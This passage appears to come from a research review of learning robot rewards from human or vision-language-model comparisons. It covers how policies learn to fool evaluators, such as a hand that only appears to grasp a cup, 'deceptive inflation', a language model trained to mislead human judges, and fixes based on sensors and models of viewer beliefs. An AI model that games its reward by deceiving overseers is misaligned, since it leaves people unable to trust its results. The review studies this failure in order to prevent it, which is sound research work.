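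If all three are true, training makes the behaviors more common. Perception experiments provide evidence only about how behaviors look, and many of them found that people overlook something, such as a ball's extra speed. An overlooked flaw doesn't lower the agent's reward, but it doesn't raise it either unless it comes with something viewers like. The argument is strongest when the flaw itself makes the behavior look good, as when a hand only seems to hold a cup.

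### Random mistakes cost labels

Imagine viewers who would choose the better of two clips 90% of the time, but whose faulty button reverses 20% of their answers at random. The better clip still wins 74% of the labels:

> 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The first product counts right choices that the button leaves unchanged, and the second counts wrong choices that it corrects. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the better behavior's lead falls from ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20 points, to ln(0.74 / 0.26), or 1.05. It stays ahead as long as the button reverses fewer than half of the answers. Christiano and colleagues also rescaled the predicted rewards to a fixed spread before training the policy, so halving every lead would barely change the rewards the policy learns from.

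The majority of 5 labels is right 99% of the time with a working button, but reaching the same accuracy with the faulty one takes 21 labels. A team with only a few hundred labels may not have enough for that, so random error can still ruin a training run.

### More labels make a shared mistake firmer

Now suppose the button works, but 60% of viewers prefer a false grasp, where the hand is only in front of the object, to a real one. The fitted reward is then ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41 points, higher for the false grasp. The real grasp wins a majority by chance 17% of the time with 10 labels, about 2% of the time with 100, and practically never with 1,000. The faulty button would shrink the false grasp's lead to 0.24 points but wouldn't reverse it.

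A policy can learn a false grasp even when viewers don't prefer it. In the earlier example, viewers couldn't tell it from a real one, and both scored 2.20 points more than a hand far from the object. Training then favors whichever grasp the policy can produce more reliably. A false grasp that works on 95% of attempts averages 2.09 points, while a half-learned real grasp that works on 30% averages 0.66. If 60% of viewers could see that the real grasp was better, it would score 2.60 points, but it would still have to work on about 80% of attempts to match the false grasp's average.

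*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared random and patterned mistakes, using a VLM as the judge. A simulated arm tried either to stack one cube on another or to place a cube in a tray. In each round, the arm made 100 attempts, the VLM picked out the ones that looked successful from a single camera, and the software adjusted the arm's controller to imitate them. In a parallel version, the researchers shuffled the verdicts so that the same number of real successes and real failures passed, but at random.

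In the worst setting, the cube ended up on the table behind the tray in 15.4% of final attempts when training used the VLM's own verdicts, and in 1.2% when it used shuffled ones. The success rates were 75.8% and 92.8%, respectively. By design, both sets of verdicts had the same number of mistakes in each batch, so the difference came from which attempts the VLM misjudged.

The effect was clear in only four of eight combinations of judge, task and camera. In the other four, it was too small to distinguish from chance with only five runs per combination. In six of seven settings in an earlier version of the experiment, training on the VLM's verdicts still reduced the failures that the VLM tended to accept. Its mistakes mostly slowed the removal of these failures, and made them more common in only one setting.

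### What a reward model learns from fooled viewers

Christiano and colleagues' reward model took the agent's observations and actions as input, not the clips that people viewed. For a simulated robot, these inputs are usually numbers such as joint angles and speeds. Someone could object that a reward model given the simulation's full state would distinguish a real grasp from a false one even if viewers couldn't.

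A reward model that can measure the gap between hand and cup could distinguish a real grasp from a false one, in which the hand only appears to hold the cup. But it would still have to learn from human labels which grasp is better. If most viewers prefer the false grasp, the model will use the gap measurement to score that grasp higher. A model given only the image might do less harm, because it might fail to distinguish the two grasps and score them the same.

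Full information could help when viewers are fooled only some of the time. Suppose the hand blocks the view of the cup in one false grasp out of five, and viewers judge the other four correctly. A simple rule, such as rewarding a small distance between hand and cup, fits most of the labels, and the network may apply it to the blocked cases too. Christiano and colleagues used standard techniques that discourage needlessly complicated fits, which could favor such a rule. But if the policy starts to block the view more often, those cases will make up more of the labels, and the network will be more likely to learn the exception. Nobody seems to have tested which effect is stronger.

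Reward models also tend to reward whatever usually comes before success. In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), simulated robots trained with 1,400 computer-generated labels did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The paper suggests that the reward model had given credit to behaviors that typically lead to high reward. This credit helps an agent learn, but it also lets a robot hand earn reward for being in a promising position before it touches anything.

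### How training spreads an attractive failure

The best measurements of how a policy responds to a flawed visual reward come from *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The study trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from Robometer, a reward model that rates images of a robot against a written instruction. It also trained the arm on scores from a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, and on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened. Before training, the arm opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and only the upper drawer in 14.1%.

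| Source of the reward | Change in successes | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The last figure is small enough to be chance. The researchers then ran each policy on a real arm for 120 trials. The wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

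Robometer didn't even prefer the wrong drawer. Its average score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, but only 0.32 over all attempts, because most attempts achieved little. Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the ideal outcome when training rewards high scores but also holds the policy close to its starting behavior:

> new frequency of an attempt ∝ old frequency × exp(score / β)

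A smaller *β* means that training pushes harder toward high scores. As a rough check, we can give every attempt the average score for its type, about 0.18 for the remaining failures, and set *β* to 0.5 to match how far training went. The formula then predicts 30% successes and 23% wrong-drawer failures, compared with measured rates of about 27% and 25%.

A behavior can therefore spread if it looks better than the attempts it replaces, even if it looks worse than success. A false grasp that most viewers rank below a real one can still become more common while the agent is mostly flailing. If training selects more strongly for high scores, the behavior that most often gets the very highest scores should take over, and that behavior may or may not be the real grasp.

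The same rule predicts where a flawed reward does no damage. In a second task, the arm had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. It tended to choose a cube by its position, so every wrong stack replaced a right one. Luo and colleagues used Robometer's scores for the untrained policy's attempts to predict that training would increase wrong stacks in one arrangement of the cubes but not in two others. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

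These experiments test whether a policy learns behavior that the judge overrates. They don't show that people would overrate it, since anyone can see which drawer is open. The arm also opened the wrong drawer about one time in seven before training, so the reward only had to make an existing error more frequent.

A rare misleading behavior may never occur in training, and if it does, viewers will probably not see it. The backflip training in 2017 covered about 70 hours of simulated experience, or 168,000 stretches of 1.5 seconds, so a behavior that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 stretches would probably occur once or twice. But viewers made only 900 comparisons, which contain 1,800 clips, so the chance that any viewer saw the behavior is about 2%. If the agent learned the behavior without any viewer having seen it, the cause would be a wrong prediction by the reward model, not a visual error.

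The objection is weaker for the false grasp because a false grasp is easier to produce by accident than a real one. If a randomly placed hand has a 1 in 10 chance of being in the right place along each of three directions, it lines up with the cup on the screen 1 time in 100 but reaches the cup only 1 time in 1,000. A real grasp also requires the hand to close its fingers at the right moment. Viewers may also prefer a hand that covers half the cup to one that covers none, so the policy could learn the full illusion gradually.

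### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a theory of how a policy can go wrong when it learns from fooled viewers. In the theory, a viewer sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers the clip with the higher expected value under that belief. The learning software is designed as if the viewer saw everything. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore trains the policy to maximize how good its behavior looks on average, rather than how good it is.

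How good a policy looks differs from how good it is because viewers overestimate some results and underestimate others. Averaged over everything the policy does,

> apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Lang and colleagues compare the policy that looks best with the policy that is truly best, and define two failures:

- **Deceptive inflation:** viewers overestimate the learned policy's results by more, and it looks better to them.
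- **Overjustification:** viewers underestimate the learned policy's results by less, but its results are truly worse.

They prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best one doesn't look best, at least one of these failures must occur. A learned policy with a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the best policy must be overestimated more or underestimated less. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate this as an inequality in which the policy gains at least as much from misjudgment as it gives up in true value. Behavior counts as "deceptive" here if it systematically gives viewers false beliefs and this improves its score, whether or not there is any intent to deceive.

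The examples involve a software assistant whose viewer sees only a log file. In one, the assistant may install an extra package. A failed installation leaves an error message, while a successful one leaves no trace unless the assistant turns on detailed logging, which clutters the log.

The same payoffs apply to a robot with its back to a camera. It can put a cup on a shelf, but its body hides both from view. A cup on the shelf earns 5 points, a dropped cup rolls into view and loses 1 point, and doing nothing earns 0. After a success, the robot can step aside to show the cup, which delays its next job and subtracts 1 point. It succeeds on 90% of its tries. When neither a dropped cup nor the shelf is visible, a trusting viewer thinks there is a 90% chance that the cup is on the shelf, and a skeptical viewer thinks the chance is 40%.

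| What the robot does | True average | Apparent value to a trusting viewer | Apparent value to a skeptical viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the cup away | 4.4 | 3.95 | 1.7 |
| Puts the cup away and steps aside | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

The robot learns to do nothing when viewers are trusting (deceptive inflation) and to step aside every time when they are skeptical (overjustification). The learned behavior switches when viewers are 70% sure that the cup is on the shelf. No level of trust teaches the robot to simply put the cup away, because doing nothing looks exactly like success and never risks a visible drop.

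The false grasp is a case of deceptive inflation because viewers think the hand is holding an object it hasn't touched. A robot might also swing its arm wide so that people can tell early which cup it is reaching for. This would be overjustifying if labelers rewarded the swing and the detour wasted time.

Lang and colleagues tested their log-file examples with simulated viewers. The learned behavior changed where the theory predicted, except at four settings in the example with the extra package. They acknowledge that real people don't form beliefs about everything that could have happened and average over them. But the theory allows viewers to hold any belief, so it also covers someone who is fooled by a picture that contains the evidence. Perception experiments are needed to find out which beliefs viewers will hold, because the theory can't predict them.

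Later work has mostly extended the theory. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) explores attributing a viewer's approval to the behavior they thought they saw. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes evaluators' inability to observe everything from their tendency to mispredict what will happen after they give their verdict. People who label robot videos face both problems when a clip from one camera ends before the cup is off the table.

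### Whether viewers would catch the trick

Another objection is that people label new clips throughout training, so if the robot starts doing something silly, they will see it and vote against it. Christiano and colleagues found that fresh labels stopped agents from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

New labels correct a reward model's mistaken score when the viewers are right, but reinforce it when the viewers make the same mistake. The 2017 tests of fresh labels can't show how often viewers make such mistakes, because those tests used computer-generated labels, which no camera angle can distort. The researchers also reduced the labeling rate as training went on, roughly halving it each time the amount of training doubled, so a trick that emerged late would get less scrutiny.

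Viewers might become suspicious over time. In the cupboard example, someone who kept finding the shelf empty would soon stop giving the robot credit. Lang and colleagues note that a viewer who knew exactly how the policy behaved, and reasoned perfectly, would judge it correctly on average even without seeing anything. But labelers seldom find out what was behind the robot, and the 2017 contractors were told to judge only what they saw in the clip. OpenAI's researchers eventually noticed that their simulated hand wasn't grasping anything, and fixed the problem by changing the display.

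Catching errors may also get harder as a robot improves. Guan and colleagues trained their tray controller on the simulator's record of real successes, so visual errors could not earn reward. They used a VLM only to monitor the results. Training raised the success rate from 66.8% to 97.0% and cut "hovers", in which the gripper still held the cube above the tray floor, from 15.9% of attempts to 1.8%. But the VLM accepted 50.0% of the remaining hovers as successes, up from 31.1%. A larger share of them were below the tray's rim, which can hide the gap under the cube from a low camera. In a separate test, the VLM accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it.

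The training was still a clear improvement, since undetected hovers fell from 5.0% of attempts to 0.9%. Part of the shift may also come from the controller's design, which used the same height setting for successful placements and hovers. But the shift suggests that a labeler who easily caught an agent's early mistakes could do worse on the ones that are left.

### Simulated labelers and the errors they leave out

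Researchers who want to know how their algorithms handle bad labels usually simulate the labeler. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, created a standard set of simulated labelers for two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. All of them start from the true reward, and each has at most one weakness:

| Labeler | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with more reward |
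| Noisy | Follows the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so close calls are often wrong |
| Careless | Reverses 10% of its answers |
| Short-sighted | Gives less weight to earlier moments, so reward ten steps before the end counts for about a third |
| Skipping | Declines to answer when neither clip is any good |
| Tie-calling | Calls a tie when the rewards are close |

The two algorithms tested often did poorly with noisy and careless labelers. Skipping comparisons and calling ties did not hurt performance in this way, and on a four-legged walker they led to better results than perfect labels.

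Only the short-sighted labeler makes systematic errors, because it reliably prefers a clip that ends well to one that was better overall. All the labelers read the reward directly from the simulator rather than judging from camera images, so they cannot mistake a hand in front of a cup for a grasp.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, made simulated errors more like human ones by making them depend on the clips being compared. In some versions, the simulated labeler was more likely to err when two clips were similar, or when the agent used much more torque in one than in the other. In another, the errors fell on the pairs for which the reward model's predictions were least certain. The table shows how an algorithm designed to find and correct wrong labels scored with those errors and with the same number of random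 ones. Scores are averages of five runs, and higher is better.

| Simulated body | Share of labels wrong | Score with random errors | Score with errors on the hardest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 10% | 848 | 918 |
| HalfCheetah | 10% | 652 | 550 |
| Quadruped | 10% | 575 | 460 |
| Walker | 30% | 363 | 498 |
| HalfCheetah | 30% | 473 | 182 |
| Quadruped | 30% | 313 | 195 |

The researchers found that when 10% of labels were wrong, clip-dependent errors did more damage than random ones 83% of the time, counting every type of clip-dependent error they tested. The runs varied widely, so the smaller differences may be chance.

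Labeling errors can also be harmless, depending on where they fall. When a small VLM labeled images of a pole balancing on a cart, it was wrong 45.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. The agent still learned to balance the pole fairly well, while an agent trained with the same share of random errors failed completely. Most of the VLM's mistakes involved images that looked alike, where a wrong answer matters little. The error rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much harm a set of labels will do.

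Even these simulated labelers have no shared bias toward misleading images. The software reverses the correct answers for selected pairs of clips, but it doesn't favor clips in which a hand only appears to touch a cup. A labeler with that bias would be easy to build. It could compute the true reward but ignore distance along the camera's line of sight, so that a hand 20 centimeters in front of a cup counts as touching it. Researchers could then vary the share of labelers with this bias and record when the policy starts to produce false grasps. They would still need experiments with people to learn what share of human labelers have it.

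### Cases from real training

OpenAI's grasping hand appears to be the only documented case in which an embodied agent learned a behavior because it fooled human viewers, and the evidence for it is descriptive rather than quantitative. Lang and colleagues cite the case, and *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* builds its explanation around it. The missing torque penalty is less direct evidence, since it shows only what the designers expected viewers to miss.

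The closest measurements don't combine robots with human judges. Luo and colleagues and Guan and colleagues worked with robots but used machine judges. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested human evaluators, but on written answers and computer programs. People's approval of wrong answers rose much more when the researchers trained a language model on an imperfect reward than when they trained it on correctness. This shows that training can exploit the weaknesses of human judges, though weaknesses in reading an argument may have little in common with weaknesses in judging depth.

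The lack of reported cases is weak evidence about how common the problem is. Few teams train robots on untrained viewers' comparisons, and those that do rarely check the labels against contact forces or object positions. Without such a check, a grasp that only looked successful would appear in the results as a success.

A direct test would use the drawer experiment's design with human viewers. Starting from the same policy, a team would train one set of policies on people's labels from a single camera and another set on the simulator's record, then count the false grasps in each. If both sets produced about the same number, the argument would fail for that task. At the contractors' pace of 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, people could provide 700 labels for each of three runs in two or three hours.

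## Sensors, machine judges and models of the viewer as corrections

A team that logs contact forces to find false grasps after training could also use the log during training. It could instead have a machine do the labeling, or keep the human labels and work out what the viewers thought they saw. Which approach helps depends on the kind of mistake.

### Measuring what viewers can't see

A simulator computes every contact force, joint torque and object position. The simplest way to combine such a measurement with human preferences is to subtract a penalty:

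> combined reward = learned reward − *w* × measured cost

The energy penalty accounts for what viewers can't see, but their labels don't determine its weight, *w*. Suppose 60% of viewers prefer a brisk gait to a gentle one, and the brisk gait uses 50 joules more per clip. Under the basic Bradley-Terry formula, the brisk gait leads by 0.41 points. It still wins if *w* is 0.005 points per joule, which subtracts 0.25 points, but loses if *w* is 0.01, which subtracts 0.5. The result also depends on the scale of the learned reward, which Christiano and colleagues changed before training the policy. If rescaling doubled the lead to 0.82 points, the brisk gait would win even with *w* at 0.01.

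A hard limit requires no exchange rate, but someone still has to choose its value. A limit of 5 newtons per finger seems generous for the earlier example, where each finger had to press with 2.9 newtons to hold a 0.3-kilogram cup. But if the cup is wet and the friction coefficient drops from 0.5 to 0.2, each finger needs about 7.4 newtons, and the robot can't hold the cup without exceeding the limit.

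The software could also overrule viewers, for example by not counting a grasp unless the log shows the fingers touching the cup. That would stop the hand from earning reward by hovering in front of the cup. But the agent could then earn reward by resting one finger on the cup, so someone would have to write a better definition of a grasp, which preference learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

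For RoboGrade's simulated basket task, Navasardyan and colleagues defined harm to include drops, displaced objects, and collisions of the robot or the object it held with the table. Someone has to decide how hard a held object may touch the table before a placement counts as a collision. The datasets they drew on also differ on a more basic question, how to label attempts in which the robot recovered from an error. AgiBot World can attach an error label to an attempt in which the robot dropped something and still finished, while REBOOT groups recovered attempts with failures. To set the penalties in their score, the researchers collected people's feedback on candidate scores and adjusted the weights. It is sensible to have people decide how much an event matters once sensors have established that it happened.

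Another option is to show viewers the measurement, for instance by coloring the robot's fingertips according to force. Viewers can then weigh the force themselves, so no one has to choose *w*. But they would need to know how much force is too much and have one more thing to watch in a second and a half.

Measurements can also miss faults in the simulator. If a fault makes a ball leave the hand too fast, the log records only a fast throw. A program could catch the fault by comparing the ball's energy with the work done by the motors, but someone would have to think to write it.

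Hand-written rewards can also include terms that a task doesn't need. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated arm to sweep a cube into a hole. Labels computed from the task's standard reward led to worse results than labels from a VLM. The researchers suspect that a reward term for grasping the cube caused the gap, since the arm only had to push it. They ran each method three times, so this explanation is tentative.

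### Replacing the viewer with a VLM

RL-VLM-F keeps the training loop from 2017 but replaces the person with a vision-language model (VLM). The software picks two images at random from the agent's recent behavior and gives them to the VLM with a one-sentence goal, such as folding a cloth diagonally. The VLM first describes both images and how they differ with respect to the goal. In a second query, it uses that description to choose the better image, or answers that it is unsure or that there is no difference. The software discards the unsure and no-difference answers and fits a reward model to the rest with the Bradley-Terry formula.

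Wang and colleagues used Gemini Pro for six simulated tasks and GPT-4V for folding cloth, because Gemini Pro did badly on that task. On six of the seven tasks, the agents matched or outperformed agents trained on computed labels. Asking the VLM to compare images worked better than asking it to score each one from 0 to 1. This may be because a model that overrates every image equally can still pick the better of two.

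The method compares still images, so it can't judge a gait, a jerky movement or the speed of a throw. In the three robot-arm tasks, the researchers also erased the robot from the images so that the VLM would focus on the object. This rules out the false grasp, since the images no longer show a hand that could appear to hold the object. But erasing the robot works only when the object's position shows whether the robot has succeeded, as it does with a drawer or a ball.

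### VLMs as judges of recorded attempts

In FailBench, Navasardyan and colleagues showed 13 models 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 public sources and asked whether each one had succeeded. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Six models were general-purpose VLMs (Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and three sizes of Qwen3-VL). Two were built for robotics (Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 and HY-Embodied-0.5), and five were built to detect failures or score attempts (Guardian, RoboReward-8B, ViFailback-8B, RoboFAC-7B and FailSense-Calvin-3B).

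Gemini 3 Flash did best, with an average of 77%. Seven of the sources show how much the results varied:

| Tasks in the source | Best model | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Six tasks with staged errors in grasp, position or orientation | 95% | 72% |
| Moving items from bin to bin | 89% | 61% |
| Picking, placing and pushing on a table | 84% | 66% |
| Stacking, inserting, clipping and folding | 78% | 60% |
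| Kitchen-style tasks with deliberate mistakes | 75% | 61% |
| A broad mix of 15 manipulation skills | 71% | 57% |
| Assembling parts on a task board | 60% | 52% |

The sources also differ in their cameras and in how the failures came about, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the task. But a lack of camera views doesn't explain the poor results on assembly, because those clips came from three cameras, one of them on the robot's wrist. For picking, placing and pushing, the models saw only the first and last frames from three cameras, and the best model still reached 84%.

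Pooling the models' verdicts helped little. A majority vote of the three strongest models scored 78% overall and only 55% on assembly. Cropping the picture to the area that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's average from 77.3% to 79.7%. It corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. The highest assembly score in any cropping test was 65%.

All five models with specialized training scored below the general models they were built from. RoboFAC-7B had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of the clips in that test were failures. On 60 clips from the same source, half of them successes, it labeled 58 as failures. RoboReward-8B scored 62% on FailBench. It was one of the models that trained a robot arm to open the wrong drawer more often in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

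The researchers also read the written reasoning of Gemma 4 31B and found that it tended to judge attempts successful when the evidence was unclear. In one clip, the grapes appeared to be between the gripper's fingers in one camera's view, but two other cameras showed them still on the table. The VLM received all three views and still labeled the attempt a success. OpenAI's viewers had made a similar mistake with a single view. In the clips the researchers inspected, the models usually detected when a robot handled the wrong object, but usually missed a slipping grasp or a gripper that closed on nothing. The researchers read only a small share of the errors, and did so informally. Four of the sources had recorded forces or sound as well, but the models received only images, so it is unclear how much those recordings would have helped.

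### Harm, retries and physical glitches

RoboGrade tested whether VLMs can judge how well a robot carried out a task. Navasardyan and colleagues had 11 VLMs label the 2,301 clips and calculated the 0-to-5 quality score from those labels. The table shows the three best models and the weakest. The middle columns show balanced accuracy, and the last shows how often the model's score exactly matched the reference score.

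| Model | Completion | Severity of harm | Number of retries | Exact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.7% | 57.1% | 58.4% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 54.7% | 50.8% | 54.8% |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 84.2% | 51.9% | 52.8% | 51.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 51.1% | 34.2% | 31.0% | 32.5% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 33% | |

The other seven models were TypeSafe Jev 1.14, GLM 5.3 Flash, Qwen 3.5-9B and 3.5-4B, Gemma 4 31B, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and Cosmos-Reason2-32B. A judge that gave every clip 5 points would have matched about 35% of the scores, because that share of the clips show a success without harm or retries. Gemma 4 12B matched fewer.

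Claude Opus 5.5 was off by about half a point on average. It correctly labeled more than 93% of the clips that showed no harm, but it missed most severe accidents. The test was strict, because a model generally got no credit for an event if its timing was off by more than three seconds. Some mismatches may also come from errors in the reference labels. No people took the test, so these figures don't show whether a person would have done better.

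A machine judge doesn't get tired or look away, but it may not receive every frame. Models that couldn't take video as input got 32 frames from each camera. In a one-minute clip, that is one frame every 1.9 seconds, so a drop that lasts half a second happens entirely between frames 73% of the time.

In *Physion-Eval*, Zhang and colleagues compared people with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, four Gemini models (3.0 Pro, 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash Lite), two sizes of Qwen3-VL, and Cosmos Reason 1 and 2. The best model scores were equivalent to about 60% correct for third-person video and 55% for first-person video, lower than untrained viewers scored. The models mostly called everything realistic. Gemini 3.0 Pro judged about 74% of the glitched third-person clips and 90% of the glitched first-person clips realistic. Showing the models more frames or letting them reason for longer made little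 difference.

Several of these models now have successors, including some in the RoboGrade test, so the gap may have narrowed. In *PHYPROBE* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro rated real videos as more plausible than generated ones in 95% of pairs on one benchmark and 86% on another. When both videos were generated, it agreed with human ratings in 70% to 74% of pairs. Comparing clips may be easier for a VLM than accepting or rejecting a single one, but Gemini may also have preferred the real videos just because they looked better.

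### A video evaluator trained on human ratings

PhyProbe, the evaluator introduced in that paper, gives a single clip a score for how badly it violates physics. It has a *frozen encoder*, a network of 2 billion parameters that turns video into numbers and doesn't change during training, and a small scoring network with about 1 million parameters. The scoring network learns from 371,000 pairs of videos in three ways:

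- Ranking: when one clip in a pair is known to be worse, the Bradley-Terry formula pushes its score above the other's.
- Regression: when a clip has a severity rating, usually from people, its score moves toward that rating.
- Anchoring: the scores of real clips move toward 0, and those of clearly broken clips toward 1.

The researchers included the anchors because they don't fully trust human ratings. They argue that physical glitches often come with other visual flaws, so people rate the overall quality of a video. They also argue that ratings drift as generated video improves and people expect more of it.

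The paper cites three studies for the claim about drift, but they are about manipulated photographs, errors in shadows and reflections, and AI-generated faces. They are evidence about how well people notice flaws in still images. Drift is plausible, but these studies don't establish that ratings of videos change over the years.

There is somewhat better evidence that physics and visual quality are hard to separate. PhyProbe was trained on data about physical violations, yet it matched people's general preferences in 72.7% of pairs on one benchmark, compared with 68.2% for VisionReward, which was designed to predict them. This could mean that raters confuse the two, or that videos with bad physics usually have other faults as well. Testing this would require clips that differ in physics but not in quality, which, according to the paper, no benchmark with reliable human ratings offers.

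Removing the anchors reduced accuracy on one set of real and generated pairs from 98.9% to 68.7%. It also slightly raised agreement with human ratings on both rating benchmarks, which suggests that the anchors move the score away from those ratings.

But *PHYPROBE* acknowledges that the evaluator still learns to approximate what people perceive as plausible. If people consistently overlook an error, such as a ball leaving the hand too fast, their ratings contain no information about it. The anchors may not help much with robot simulations, which are neither real footage nor the output of a video generator. The evaluator can also miss very brief violations, and it sometimes gives poor scores to real videos of unusual movement. These poor scores suggest that it would penalize a strange but efficient gait, as human viewers probably would.

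### Inferring what the viewer believed

Viewers who reward a false grasp may want the robot to hold the cup, as intended, and be wrong only about whether it does. If the software had an accurate model of their beliefs, it could reward real grasps instead.

Leon Lang and Patrick Forré (2025) develop this idea in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They describe behavior by its *features*, such as whether the robot is holding the cup, and assume that the viewer attaches a value to each one. Then

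> viewer's rating = sum of (believed amount of each feature × its value)
>
> true worth = sum of (actual amount of each feature × its value)

Ordinary training treats the rating as the worth of what the robot actually did. The alternative is to solve the first equation for the values and substitute them into the second. In the following example, the features are whether the robot holds the cup and whether the cup is cracked.

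| What happened | What the viewer believes | Rating | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hand stays away from the cup | Not held, not cracked | 0 | 0 |
| The hand hovers in front of the cup | Held, not cracked | 5 | 0 |
| The hand squeezes too hard and hides the crack | Held, not cracked | 5 | −3 |
| The hand holds a visibly cracked cup | Held, cracked | −3 | −3 |

The second row shows that holding the cup is worth 5 points. The rating in the last row is −3, so a crack is worth −8. The software can now correct the two misleading ratings. Without the last row, the viewer would never have believed that a cup was cracked, and the ratings would fit any value for a crack, even a positive one.

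In general, the viewer's beliefs must vary enough across the clips for the ratings to determine the true worth of every behavior. Lang and Forré prove that the beliefs are varied enough if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of beliefs the viewer has held. The clips don't all have to come from training, so a team could stage one with a cracked cup. The main proof assumes that viewers give exact numbers. Comparisons between clips reveal only differences in worth, but those differences are enough to find the best policy.

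Lang and colleagues had tested an earlier version on their log-file examples, using a simulated viewer and giving the software the viewer's exact beliefs. Ordinary training failed in all four settings. Training that accounted for the beliefs produced the best behavior in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback didn't fully determine the viewer's values. They also prove that if exact beliefs would be enough to determine the viewer's values, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

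With real viewers, the software needs information about what happened and what each viewer believed, and it usually has neither. The method therefore also needs a simulator's log or sensors to establish what happened, including whether the hand was touching the cup. Viewers' beliefs can't be read from their labels. One viewer may prefer a hovering hand just because it is close to the cup, while another thinks it shows a grasp. If the software treats both labels as mistakes, it will remove credit that the first viewer meant to give.

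For a sample of clips, a team could also ask viewers "Is the robot holding the cup?" and compare their answers with the contact log. This would show how often viewers are fooled, and from which camera angles. The results might not apply to another robot or another group of viewers, and viewers could become more suspicious as training went on.

Lang and Forré make a preliminary proposal to build the model of the viewer from a large pretrained AI model. It wouldn't have to match a person's beliefs exactly, as long as it could represent every set of values and ratings that the person's own beliefs allow. It would also have to predict people's mistakes, which neither FailBench nor *Physion-Eval* tested. Lang and colleagues mention the simpler option of mixing many cheap labels based on partial information with a few expensive ones based on full information. For a robot, the expensive labels could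 come from people who see several camera views and the contact log.

### Matching the correction to the mistake

The table applies the three approaches to mistakes that viewers are likely to make. The entries are inferences from the evidence above, since no one has compared the approaches on the same robot.

| Viewer's mistake | Measurement | Machine judge | Model of the viewer's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
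| Careless clicks | Helps only with events the sensors record | Helps, because extra labels are cheap | Doesn't help |
| Rewarding a false grasp | Works if someone defines a grasp | Unreliable | Works if the software knows what happened and who was fooled |
| Overlooking a grip that is too strong | Works if someone sets a limit or a penalty | Doesn't help if the force has no visible effect | Helps if viewers have also judged visible damage |
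| Accepting a throw made too fast by a simulator fault | Needs a check for that fault | May catch only obvious cases | Needs the same check |
| Preferring a familiar gait | Shows the energy cost but not how much it matters | Probably has the same preference | Depends on the reason for the preference |

In the last case, a viewer may prefer the upright stride because they mistakenly think it saves energy, and a model of the viewer could correct that mistake. But if the viewer just likes how the stride looks, there is no false belief to correct, and the team has to decide whether the robot should walk in a way that people like or one that saves power.
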